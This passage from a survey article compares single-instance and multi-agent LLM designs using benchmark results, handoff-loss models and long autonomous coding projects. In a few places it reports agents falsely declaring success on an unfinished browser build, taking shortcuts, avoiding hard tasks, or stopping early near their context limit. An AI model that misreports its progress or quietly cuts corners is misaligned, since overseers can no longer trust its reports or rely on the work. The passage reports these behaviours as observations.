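| DeepSeek V3.2, OOLONG | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek alone found the answers on OOLONG but scored zero because it wrote them in the wrong format, so its higher score with the method doesn't show that the method helped it find them. Kimi K2, which could already do the task, got much worse with the method. Wang used inputs of at most 65,536 tokens, half as long as in the original OOLONG test, so there was less for subagents to improve.

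Subagents also slowed the system down. Working alone, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a hidden item, compared with 89 seconds with one level of subagents and 345 with two. In one run, the task was to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text, but the system returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics. Some instance probably received the question without the text and answered from general knowledge.

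More levels helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs but lowered Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score from 48 with one level to 26 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder often makes and its subagents then make too. Training can reduce such mistakes. After fine-tuning on 1,000 records of a larger model's work, Qwen3 8B improved by a median of 28% across the four tests and ran more than three times as fast.

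*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) applies recursion to reasoning itself. When an instance reaches a subproblem q, it pauses and a new instance solves q. The first then continues from

y′ followed by f(q)

where y′ is its own text up to the pause and f(q) is the answer alone. The new instance can pause in the same way. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this as a stack of contexts, of which the model reads only the top one.

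With three levels of ten calls each, there are 1,000 instances at the bottom. If each wrote 80,000 tokens, together they would write 80 million, eighty times what fits in a million-token window. This gets around the context limit but saves no time, because each parent waits for its child. At 100 tokens per second, the 80 million tokens would take over nine days.

### Subagents that can ask for help

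A subagent with a bad instruction may waste most of its run before the orchestrator hears about it. Suppose a subagent takes H steps, something goes wrong at a random point, and the orchestrator can step in only at the end. The remaining time is then equally likely to be anything from zero to H, so the chance of help within d steps is

d / H

For a 50-step subagent that needs help within 5 steps, this is 10%. Shorter subagents would get help sooner but would have to hand over their work more often.

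Feng and colleagues let a subagent pause at any step and send the orchestrator its status, a request and evidence supporting the request. The orchestrator can then change the task, context, tools or number of steps, and the subagent continues with its history intact. In a test where the software removed a tool partway through, subagents recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps.

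With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, this system scored 53.9% on GAIA2, compared with 46.9% for the single agent. On GAIA, where tasks change less, it scored 78.2%, only 1.8 points above AOrchestra. Checking on subagents every few steps instead helped them handle changing tasks, but the interruptions could lower the overall success rate.

### Resuming a subagent or starting a new one

When a subagent fails, the orchestrator can give it more time or start again with a new one. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, tested both options on 423 tasks that require a program and a proof that it is correct. The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each system could make up to 50 calls to GPT-5.4 per task, including the orchestrator's own.

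In the first design, new subagents received the partial proof and some advice, but nothing else from earlier attempts. The system solved 67.8% of the tasks. Its subagents spent most of their calls searching Lean's mathematical library, often repeating searches others had made. In the first round they made 11.5 searches for every proof they submitted, about twice the rate of a single agent in its first ten calls.

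The second design let the orchestrator resume a failed subagent with its exact context, and the score rose to 81.8%. After a first failure, resumed subagents solved 38.7% of their tasks and new ones with empty contexts solved 17.9%. This comparison overstates the benefit of resuming, because the orchestrator tended to resume subagents that were already close to a proof. The number of searches is more informative. New subagents averaged 15.1 searches and resumed ones 2.3, so much of the new subagents' effort went into finding things out again.

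Yao then gave most new subagents a copy of an earlier context and the new advice. They made half as many searches but still solved only 18.0% of their tasks. Resumed subagents now solved 48.6%, and the total rose to 88.2%. Changing direction is evidently still risky even when the subagent has forgotten nothing, though the orchestrator probably also reserved it for harder cases.

One uninterrupted instance solved 95.0% of the tasks, more than any of these designs. Its lead was largest on the hardest set of tasks, at 87.1% against 72.6%. Yao suggests that each return to the orchestrator risks interrupting an approach that needs more work. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the best orchestrator and the single instance scored within a couple of points of each other.

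Designs that preserved more history mostly got better results. The one exception was the first design, whose score fell to 66.4% when Yao added resuming. The orchestrator had passed on advice full of lemma names from other subagents, which may have led the resumed ones to go back to the library. The tasks were small enough for one instance to keep its whole history in context, so the results don't show which arrangement works best when the history doesn't fit.

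### Training the orchestrator

Models can learn from examples how to divide up work. Ruan and colleagues tested a system in which the small model Qwen3 8B orchestrated Gemini 3 Flash subagents, and it solved 57.0% of GAIA tasks. After they trained Qwen on 2,000 records of Gemini's orchestration, the system solved 68.5%. The trained model also made 56% more attempts, and the cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68, so part of what it learned may be to keep trying.

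Reinforcement learning has the same problem here as with compaction, since one final reward has to cover every delegation. Feng and colleagues get additional feedback from the subagents' requests. If a subagent asks for a tool to open a spreadsheet, the model turns this into a hint about what the orchestrator should have provided. With the hint in context, the same model then computes how likely it would be to make each possible decision. Training moves the orchestrator towards those probabilities without showing it the hint. The loss is

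L = −R Σ log p(aₜ) + λ Σ D(p, p⁺)

where R is the final reward, aₜ is a decision, p and p⁺ are the probabilities without and with the hint, and D measures the difference between them. The second sum covers only decisions that the model judges responsible for the problem. If the user changed the task halfway through, the original instruction was not at fault.

A 9-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 43.8% on GAIA2 after learning from examples and 49.2% after this training. Without the hints it reached 46.1%. On GAIA, the same training raised its score from 72.4% to 77.9%.

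The largest published case is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to a survey by Zhang (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Moonshot trained it with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning and reports that it can direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps. For the later K2.6, Moonshot reports 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. These are the company's own figures of scale, and they don't measure how much the answers improve. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell products with subagents but have not disclosed whether they train models to coordinate them.

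Zhang's survey divides an orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which one to use, what to tell it, how to combine the results, and when to stop. Among 84 selected works up to 4 May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. Feng and colleagues' later system can stop a subagent or finish the task. Its reward covers these choices along with all the others, but no part of the training targets them separately.

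This is a serious gap for long research. In Wang's replication, one DeepSeek run spent more than 12 minutes writing out and rechecking its work on a simple question about frequencies. An orchestrator with 100 subagents could waste far more time on a bad approach to a proof, and it gets no signal as clear as a failed test that it should abandon the approach.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic was already selling a system of this kind in June 2025, when it published *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead instance plans the research and starts subagents that search in parallel. ZenML's summary of the post, *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, reports that Claude Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone in Anthropic's internal test. This appears to be a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50%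 to 95%.

The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. It is therefore hard to attribute the system's performance to the division of labour itself. Subagents may have helped mainly by letting the system spend more tokens than one instance could fit in its context, and only a comparison at equal token budgets could separate the two effects. Anthropic's post still persuaded some sceptics, including the programmer Willison (2025), who wrote that it had changed his mind. He had thought that one careful prompt to a strong model was usually enough.

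### Conflicting decisions

Research of this kind is mostly finding and reading things, so two subagents are unlikely to interfere with each other. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, objected in 2025 that subagents make conflicting decisions when they lack each other's context. Suppose one subagent writes the shop's payment code and stores prices in whole pence, while another writes the refund code and stores them in pounds. Neither reports its choice because it seems obvious, and each part passes its own tests, but a customer who returns a £20 shirt gets 20 pence back.

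The risk grows quickly with the number of subagents, because n of them form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten subagents form 45 pairs. If each pair has a 2% chance of making incompatible assumptions, independently of the others, the chance of at least one conflict is

1 − 0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 60%

With 100 subagents there are 4,950 pairs, and a conflict is practically certain.

The orchestrator can state shared conventions in every instruction, but only for the choices it foresees. It can also run the subagents one after another and show each one the full history of those before it. If each used 80,000 tokens, the tenth would start with 720,000 tokens in context, which is the problem subagents were supposed to solve. An option that uses fewer tokens is to let subagents only search and read while one instance makes all the changes. Most of the clear successes above, including the recursive models and Anthropic's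 product, have roughly this form.

Instances can work in parallel on a single program despite the risk of conflicts. Zhang mentions sixteen instances of Claude that built a C compiler together, though a compiler has precise rules and plenty of tests to expose a mismatch. None of the experiments above counted conflicts directly, so it's unclear how often they happen in other kinds of work.

In mathematics, the risk of conflicting assumptions depends on how the orchestrator divides the problem. Ten subagents trying unrelated approaches to a proof don't need to share assumptions. If they prove ten lemmas of the same theorem, one may prove its lemma only for continuous functions while another applies that lemma to a function that isn't continuous. Lean's checker would reject the combined proof, but in an ordinary written proof the orchestrator has to notice the mismatch itself, and the assumption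 may not appear in either subagent's report.

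## One long-running instance against many short ones

In Yao's experiments, one uninterrupted instance solved more proof tasks than any orchestrator with subagents. Information theory gives a reason to expect this. Let C be the full history of a piece of work, M a summary of it, and Y the correct answer. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard theorem, the data processing inequality:

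I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A summary cannot hold more information about the answer than the history it comes from.

The same goes for accuracy. Suppose someone has found the best possible way to get from the summary to an answer. An instance with the full history could write the same summary and then use the same method, so it can do at least as well. If P(X) is the lowest error rate that any method can reach from X, then

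P(C) ≤ P(M)

The two are equal when the summary keeps everything relevant to the answer. The same limit applies to compaction, notes and subagents' reports, whether the instances work in succession or in parallel. It doesn't apply to what a later instance learns by rerunning tests or rereading files.

### Equal budgets for thinking

A group of instances usually writes more tokens than one instance, which makes many comparisons unfair. Tran and Kiela gave both the same cap on thinking tokens. They tested Qwen3 30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on questions from FRAMES and on MuSiQue questions that each required four linked facts.

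A chain of successive instances came closest to matching the single instance. A planner divides the question into steps, the instance working on each step gets an equal share of the budget and passes a message to the next, and a final instance writes the answer. Another design gives the parts of the question to parallel instances. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across all models and both question sets.

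| Thinking tokens allowed | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Successive instances | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Parallel instances | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.6 | 39.9 |

With 100 tokens, neither a group nor a single instance can reason usefully. With more tokens, the single instance does better, although it uses fewer of the tokens it is allowed. Its lead depends heavily on the model and the questions. At 10,000 tokens, the lead over the chain ranges from 0.1 points for Gemini Pro on FRAMES to 9 points for the DeepSeek model on MuSiQue.

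With Gemini Flash on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, the single instance was right and the chain wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse happened on 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer.

These experiments favour the single instance partly because they are short. Even the largest budget is about 1% of a million-token window, so the single instance had very little history to lose track of.

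### Having the text and using it

The inequality concerns what a text contains, but a model may fail to use much of it. Tran and Kiela therefore state their result for a single instance with "perfect context utilization". Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, argues that such theorems compare ideal readers. A limited model can do better by computing more over text it already has, and exchanging messages is one way to do that. The theorem therefore can't determine which system will perform better with the same number of tokens.

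In Cao and Xie's multiplication test, their model did far better with only the last 256 tokens than with its full history, even though the full history included those tokens.

Tran and Kiela corrupted the context given to Qwen3 30B to find the point where the advantage reverses. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single instance was still ahead of the chain. At 50% the two were closer, and at 70% the chain was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar but weaker effect. Deleting tokens or adding misleading sentences reduced the single instance's lead without producing a lasting reversal.

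So the ranking can change, but these tests are a poor guide to when it changes in practice, because the context of a long proof search isn't 70% random words. To predict when a single instance should hand over its work, a developer needs to know how the instance's failure rate changes as its history builds up, and how much a handoff sets the work back.

### A failure rate that rises with the context

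Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, build a model from these two quantities. Let ε(c) be the chance that a step fails when the context holds c tokens. They convert it to

g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c))

which is nearly the same number when failures are rare. If steps fail independently and every step has to succeed, the chance of completing the task is e^(−G), where G is the sum of g over all the steps. This is the formula for a chain of dependent steps again, except that the chance of an error now depends on the length of the context.

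Their example is an instance that keeps the running balance of a ledger. The task description takes up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds another 400. They chose the failure curve for illustration:

g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c

At transaction t, a single instance has 1,000 + 400t tokens in context. Its failure rate is 0.9% on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th.

The alternative is to start a new instance for every transaction, with a 300-token summary from the one before. Each new instance has only 1,700 tokens in context, so g is always 0.0105. But starting from a summary adds a handoff loss, h. Anchan and Sen define h as the extra loss compared with starting from the full history, after allowing for the difference in context length. They set it at 0.02, which means a handoff ruins the work about 2% of the time.

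A new instance therefore costs 0.0305 per transaction. From the 12th transaction on, the single instance costs more than that. By then, though, the chain has made ten handoffs that weren't worth it, and it needs time to make up for them. Over L transactions, its total advantage is

D(L) = (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h)

where λ is the slope of the curve, k the tokens per transaction and s the length of the summary. This is positive when

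L > 2(h + λs) / (λk) = 2(0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5

The chain is therefore ahead from the 22nd transaction, although only just, with a 52.2% chance of an error-free ledger against 51.7%.

Handing over after every transaction is wasteful. If each instance handles m transactions, the handoff costs h/m per transaction, while the growth of the context within each instance's share costs about λkm/2. Longer shares reduce the first cost and raise the second. Their sum is lowest at

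m = √(2h / λk) = √(0.04 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5

For a ledger of 100 transactions, the same formulas give these chances of getting every step right:

| Transactions per instance | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 4.8% | 16% | 12% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 0.002% |

Instances that handle five transactions each would overtake the single instance at the 8th transaction, much earlier than instances that handle one each, which overtake it at the 22nd. The later crossover is therefore a result of splitting the work badly.

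Because the formula takes a square root, the best length is fairly insensitive to the inputs. A curve one-tenth as steep, or a handoff penalty ten times as large, would raise it from 4.5 transactions to 14. Both together would raise it to 45, or about 18,000 tokens of new material per instance. That is still far below a million tokens, but the formula assumes a straight line, and real curves may stay flat for a long time before they rise.

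If the curve is completely flat, the single instance always does better, because handoffs add overhead and save nothing. Tran and Kiela reach the same conclusion in a different way. If the curve rises and then levels off, one-step instances may never be worthwhile even though longer-lived ones are, because the total saving over an instance's whole share of the work has to exceed h. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, one-step instances never beat the uninterrupted one, but two-step instances always do from step 28 onward.

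### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then ran real ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Each ledger starts at 50,000 and contains deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and holds, which set an amount aside. Later transactions release a hold or reverse an earlier payment, identifying it only by its number, so the instance has to find the amount in its context or in a note. Irrelevant office memos pad each transaction to about 400 tokens.

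The single instance processes the whole ledger in one growing conversation. In the chain, each instance processes five transactions and then writes a note of up to about 225 words for the next. The researchers ran both on the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths.

The single instance's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with more than 36,000. The model's window is about 131,000 tokens, so the instance was failing most transactions with less than a third of the window full.

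To measure the handoff loss (h), the researchers had an instance process 12 transactions and then ran the next five twice, once with the full history and once from a note. On the transactions they scored, the failure rate was 5.2% with the history and 2.0% with a note of the usual length. The note was better overall because it made the context much shorter. Compared with a full history at the same context length, the note was slightly worse, with an estimated h of 0.036 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.18). The true loss could therefore be zero or five times the estimate.

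From these measurements, the model predicts that the chain will pull ahead at 10 transactions. The next table shows the percentage of ledgers on which each system succeeded. "All steps" excludes the fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong, even if the instance calculates it correctly.

| Transactions | One instance, all steps: predicted | Observed | Chain, all steps: predicted | Observed | One instance, final balance correct | Chain, final balance correct |
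|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 | 49 | 64 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 10 |

The chain did better than the single instance at every ledger length, and its success rate was within nine points of the prediction. The difference in final balances at 20 transactions could be chance (p = 0.049), but the differences on longer ledgers are very unlikely to be. The chain's advantage did not come from writing more, since at 100 transactions both systems generated about 10,000 tokens per ledger. The single instance also had to process 2 million tokens of input, compared with 0.2 million for the chain. At 20 transactions, the chain did generate twice as much text, nearly all of it in notes.

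The predictions are less impressive than they look in the table. The failure curve comes from the same single-instance runs it is meant to predict, so only the chain's columns test the model. The researchers also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs were complete. Every length they tested is well past the predicted crossover, which is uncertain, with an interval from 6 to 27. The model predicts that the single instance should win with six to nine transactions, but the researchers didn't run that test, which could have proved the model wrong.

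The handoff was also unusually easy. Releases and reversals refer to something at most 12 transactions back, and instances were instructed to record the balance, all open holds and the last 12 transactions in the note. A correct note therefore contained everything a later instance could need. Nobody can write such complete instructions for a research project, where h is probably much higher.

It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from length itself. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen gave the same model short arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. The share of wrong answers barely changed, from 5.5% to 6.0%, but the model failed to use the requested answer format in a quarter of the longest cases and none of the shortest. The ledger task differs because every step depends on the history, which may contain the instance's own mistakes. Part of the steep curve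 could therefore come from self-conditioning. Resetting the context helps in either case, but a stronger model that makes fewer mistakes may have a much flatter curve.

### The gain comes from the reset

The instances in the ledger chain worked one at a time, each waiting for the previous one's note. The work would have gone the same way if one instance had compacted its context after every five transactions, so the result doesn't show that many agents do better than one.

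Anchan and Sen say this themselves about tasks with independent branches. Suppose an instance has to process ten separate ledgers of 20 transactions each. In one continuous context, the part of the loss that comes from growing length is about

½λk × 200² = 40

If the instance clears its context before each ledger, it is

10 × ½λk × 20² = 4

A single instance that works through the ledgers one by one gets the full tenfold reduction in loss. Dividing them among ten parallel instances would save time but wouldn't make the balances more accurate.

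A larger gain with a stronger model fits the same explanation. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that includes a task with several investors' transactions buried in long price tables. GPT-5 scored 57.0 on the full tables, even with several attempts combined. It scored 96.5 when an expert had divided the task so that separate instances extracted and calculated the figures for each investor. Systems that divide work automatically gained at most 6.6 points on this task, so the size of the gain depended heavily on how the task was divided. The older GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6 with the expert's design, presumably because it couldn't do the steps reliably even in a short context.

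### When the window is large enough

Anchan and Sen's curve describes a gradual decline. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) studies the hard limit instead, using a simulator. Each task is a network of subtasks, some of which need the results of others. A model plans which agent should do each subtask and how much of each result to pass on. The simulator then calculates the quality of the final result without a language model doing any of the subtasks. Quality falls when an agent runs out of room and has to compress what it has stored, when a result gets shortened on its way to another agent, or when the plan fails to pass on a result that another agent needs.

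The researchers compared one agent with several on 50 task networks while varying the context limit per agent. Quality runs from 0 to 1.

| Context limit | One agent | Several agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0.423 | 0.725 | 0.302 |
| 32,000 | 0.649 | 0.821 | 0.172 |
| 64,000 | 0.792 | 0.852 | 0.060 |
| 128,000 | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.007 |

With 16,000 tokens of context, a single agent has to compress its results repeatedly, while several agents have more room between them. The advantage of using several agents almost disappears at 128,000 tokens, and a single agent was already better on networks of 10, 20 and 50 subtasks.

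This supports keeping work in one context as long as it fits, but much of that conclusion is built into the simulator. Simulated agents work perfectly until their context is full, whereas gpt-oss-20b failed on most transactions with two thirds of its window still empty. In practice, short contexts could therefore keep their advantage at 128,000 tokens and beyond.

Ren and colleagues checked their simulator against real runs of Claude Code, with six models as planners. Simulated scores correlated with real quality at 0.816, but leaving out one model lowered the correlation to 0.421. The check concerned which model plans best, so it is at most indirect evidence about whether one agent beats several.

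The simulator is more useful for showing how handoffs go wrong as their number grows. Raising the maximum number of agents from 16 to 64 more than doubled how many the planners used but barely changed the scores. On networks of 1,000 subtasks, Claude Opus 4.8's plans omitted 872 transfers that other subtasks depended on. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans omitted none, so an orchestrator can avoid these omissions at that scale, but it has to be very careful.

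### A million steps with nothing lost

If the whole state of the work fits into a short note, a chain of instances can be extraordinarily long. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes

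2ⁿ − 1

moves. Leading reasoning models that write out the full solution usually manage five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, and then their success rate collapses to zero. The researchers solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error.

A new instance of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning, handled each move. It read the strategy, the previous move and the position of all the disks, then returned the next move and the new position, which the harness passed to the next instance. In tests with different numbers of disks, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the puzzle grew, as one would expect if no instance ever sees more than one position. The small remaining errors would still have ruined a run of this length, so the system drew at least three answers for each move and chose among them by vote.

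Anchan and Sen's model shows why the complete position matters. However good each instance is, the chance of success over L steps can't exceed

e^(−(L − 1)h)

A 90% chance of success over a million steps requires h to be about one in ten million. At the illustrative ledger's value of 0.02, the limit on the chance of success falls below 50% after 36 steps. No ordinary summary could meet the one-in-ten-million requirement, but a list of the positions of 20 disks can, because the next move depends on nothing else about the past.

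*LEAD* (2026) uses the same one-move design as a comparison on the Towers of Hanoi and a checker-jumping puzzle, and credits it with removing the build-up of errors caused by a model's own history. But an instance that sees only the current position cannot notice when an earlier instance has passed on the wrong position.

The moves also have to happen in order, so extra instances could speed up the voting but not the sequence. At one second per move, the 20-disk puzzle would take 12 days. Meyerson and colleagues gave every instance the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a chain can carry out a plan without error, not whether it could have found one. A proof search has neither a known strategy nor a short list that fully describes its state.

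### What parallel work adds

The ledger and the Towers of Hanoi are chains of dependent steps, and successive instances did well on both. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* what happens when instances divide such work and run in parallel. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of group the agents worked independently, in another they talked to one another, in a third they had an orchestrator, and in the fourth they had an orchestrator and also talked to one another. All systems had the same limit on total steps, so each agent in a group got fewer steps than the single agent.

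On PlanCraft, where an agent makes objects in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 0.568 on average, and every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower. To make a stone wall, the single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. In one kind of group, an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages used up the budget.

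On financial analysis, every kind of group outscored the single agent, by 57% to 81%. Groups with an orchestrator did best, raising the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. A question about a merger may require news reports, regulatory filings and other sources that don't depend on one another. The single agent spent many turns searching these one at a time and didn't cover enough, whereas a group could search several at once.

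The differences were smaller on the other tasks. On web research, independent agents did 35% worse than a single agent, and agents that talked to one another did 9% better. Groups ranged from 11% worse to 6% better on office tasks, and from 15% to 2% worse on software bugs.

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. This fits the results on PlanCraft, where the single agent was above the threshold, and finance, where it was below, so whether the steps depend on each other may not fully explain the difference between the two. The threshold isn't strict, since one kind of group gained slightly on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 0.629. In cross-validation, the researchers' full statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance, though it picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out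 cases.

The paper estimates that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and groups with an orchestrator 4.4 times, based on the extra work visible in the agents' records. A group's failure rate is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. By either measure, groups that check their results contain errors better than groups that don't.

These tasks were too short to provide much evidence about context limits. A three-turn job in Minecraft doesn't build up a long history, so using a group adds coordination overhead without improving accuracy per step. The gains in finance came from covering more material within the budget, which is a separate benefit from keeping contexts short. For someone reconciling a long ledger, resets should therefore help and splitting the sequence among parallel instances should hurt, while an investigation of ten unrelated sources could benefit from both.

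The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones will score above 45% on many more tasks of this kind. If the threshold holds, parallel groups will keep losing their advantage on work that a single instance can already do. Most hard research problems are still below the threshold, but the small gain on web research shows that this isn't enough for parallel groups to help much. The problem must also divide into parts that don't need each other's results.

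## What long runs in practice show

Most of the comparisons between one instance and several used tasks that take minutes or hours. Developers have also let models work on a single project for days or weeks. These runs test whether work far too long to fit in any context window can still produce something useful, though they are not controlled experiments.

### Stopping before the window is full

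An instance can stop working before it runs out of context. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up long jobs too early as it approached its context limit, which the company calls "context anxiety". Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two Claude models that automatically receive a running count of their remaining tokens. That count may have contributed to the problem, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

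Anthropic's post on harness design explains that after compaction, the same agent carries on with a shortened history and may still finish early. Its engineers therefore cleared the context and started a new instance with a structured handoff note. It isn't obvious why this would work better, since the model continues from a summary in both cases. Perhaps a compacted history still reads like the late stage of a long job, while a handoff note reads like the start of one.

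With Opus 4.5, the early stopping was "gone" according to the first account and "largely removed" according to the second. The resets now only added tokens and delay, so the engineers dropped them and let one session run through a whole project with automatic compaction.

Cursor had a worse experience with the same model. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Opus 4.5 tends to stop early and take shortcuts, and that GPT-5.2 is much better at long autonomous work. He doesn't connect these problems with the context limit, so both companies could be right. Neither company says how often the model stopped early.

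If Anthropic's account is right, how long an instance could work productively depended partly on a quirk of one model, and a harness designed around that quirk was out of date by the next release.

### Projects of hours, days and weeks

The best-documented long runs are software projects. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic. Lin reports on a web browser and on the conversion of Cursor's own code from one interface framework to another. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) explains how he moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The table also includes a music program that Anthropic used to test its harness.

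| Project | Duration | Instances | Context | Human involvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music program (Anthropic) | About 4 hours | Planner, builder and evaluator | Automatic compaction | One-sentence request, after much work on the harness | Core features worked, some were missing |
| C compiler (Carlini) | 2 weeks | 16 at a time, nearly 2,000 sessions | Empty at the start of each session, notes in shared files | Wrote tests and changed them when agents got stuck | Compiles Linux, but can't fully replace an ordinary compiler |
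| Web browser (Lin) | About a week | Hundreds at a time | Summaries at the limit, rewritten notes, fresh starts | Wrote instructions, no intervention after the start | Over a million lines, mostly working |
| Framework conversion (Lin) | Over 3 weeks | Not given | Not given | Careful review still to come | Passed automatic checks |
| Bun port (Sumner) | 11 days | Up to 64 at a time, about 50 workflows | Separate contexts for writing and reviewing | One engineer monitored most of the run | Passed all existing tests, 19 known regressions |

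All of these accounts come from the people who ran the projects. Sumner also works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model he used.

### A compiler from 2,000 sessions

Each of Carlini's 16 agents ran in a loop, with no orchestrator. Each session of Claude Opus 4.6 started with an empty context, read the project's notes and picked a task. It claimed the task by writing a small file, so other agents would choose something else. When it finished, it merged its changes with theirs, and the loop started a new session.

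The project lasted two weeks, but each session was much shorter. The agents wrote 140 million tokens in total, or about 70,000 per session, which is 7% of a million-token window (tool results took up more). If the 16 agents ran around the clock, they wrote about 116 tokens per second combined. A single instance writing 100 tokens per second without pausing could nearly match that. Much of the time presumably went on running programs and tests, so the parallel agents may have saved time mainly by waiting at the same time.

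Agents had to spend significant time getting oriented in each new session, so Carlini told them to keep progress files up to date. When they were stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of failed approaches. He also limited test output to a few lines and sent the details to a log. OpenAI similarly gives its own programming agents a file of roughly 100 lines that points to a larger directory of documents, because a single long manual quickly filled up with outdated rules.

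While hundreds of independent tests were failing, dividing the work was easy because each agent could take a different test. But on the Linux kernel, all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so adding agents didn't help. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler for a random selection of the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault was probably in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and giving it fewer files narrowed down the location. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files.

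Work on the kernel seemed impossible to divide until Carlini found a way to test its parts separately. This is encouraging for parallel work in research, but a human found the method, and it relied on comparison with an existing correct compiler, whereas a new theorem has no such reference.

Towards the end, new features frequently broke old ones, even after he tightened the tests. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and passed 99% of most test suites, but the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off. According to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. We can't tell from this run whether the late breakages came from a memory limit, since each new session had only a small part of the program in context, or from the limit of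 Opus 4.6's ability.

### Hundreds of agents at Cursor

Lin first asked Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine and kept telling it to continue. It lost track of the work and repeatedly declared success when it was far from finished. He then tried a group of equal agents that claimed tasks through a shared file. Only one agent could change the file at a time, so 20 agents slowed to the output of one to three. Removing this restriction reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

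The final design has a planner that owns the whole project and can give parts of it to subplanners. Workers do individual tasks on their own copies of the code and don't communicate with one another. According to Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, each worker's report includes the finished work along with concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the plan. This partly makes up for subagents' tendency to leave out whatever nobody asked about.

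The browser system made up to about 1,000 code changes per hour and 10 million tool calls in a week. Lin deliberately let some changes contain errors. When he required every change to be correct, one typing mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. With the looser rule, the error rate stayed small and roughly constant because other agents repaired the errors. Errors do much less harm in this kind of work than in the ledger or the Towers of Hanoi, where one uncorrected error ruins everything that follows.

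Long-running agents still drifted. To counter this, the harness had agents summarise their history at the context limit and rewrite their notes instead of adding to them, and it repeated the goal in their instructions. In January, Lin still wanted periodic fresh starts to prevent "drift and tunnel vision". He gives no measurements with and without these features, so it is unclear which helped.

None of them could repair a bad initial specification. An early version of the browser, which didn't support JavaScript, ended up with an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser, and Lin blames his own instructions for this. In a later run, agents split the program into many smaller parts and badly damaged it, but they had it working again within a few days.

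### Bun in 11 days

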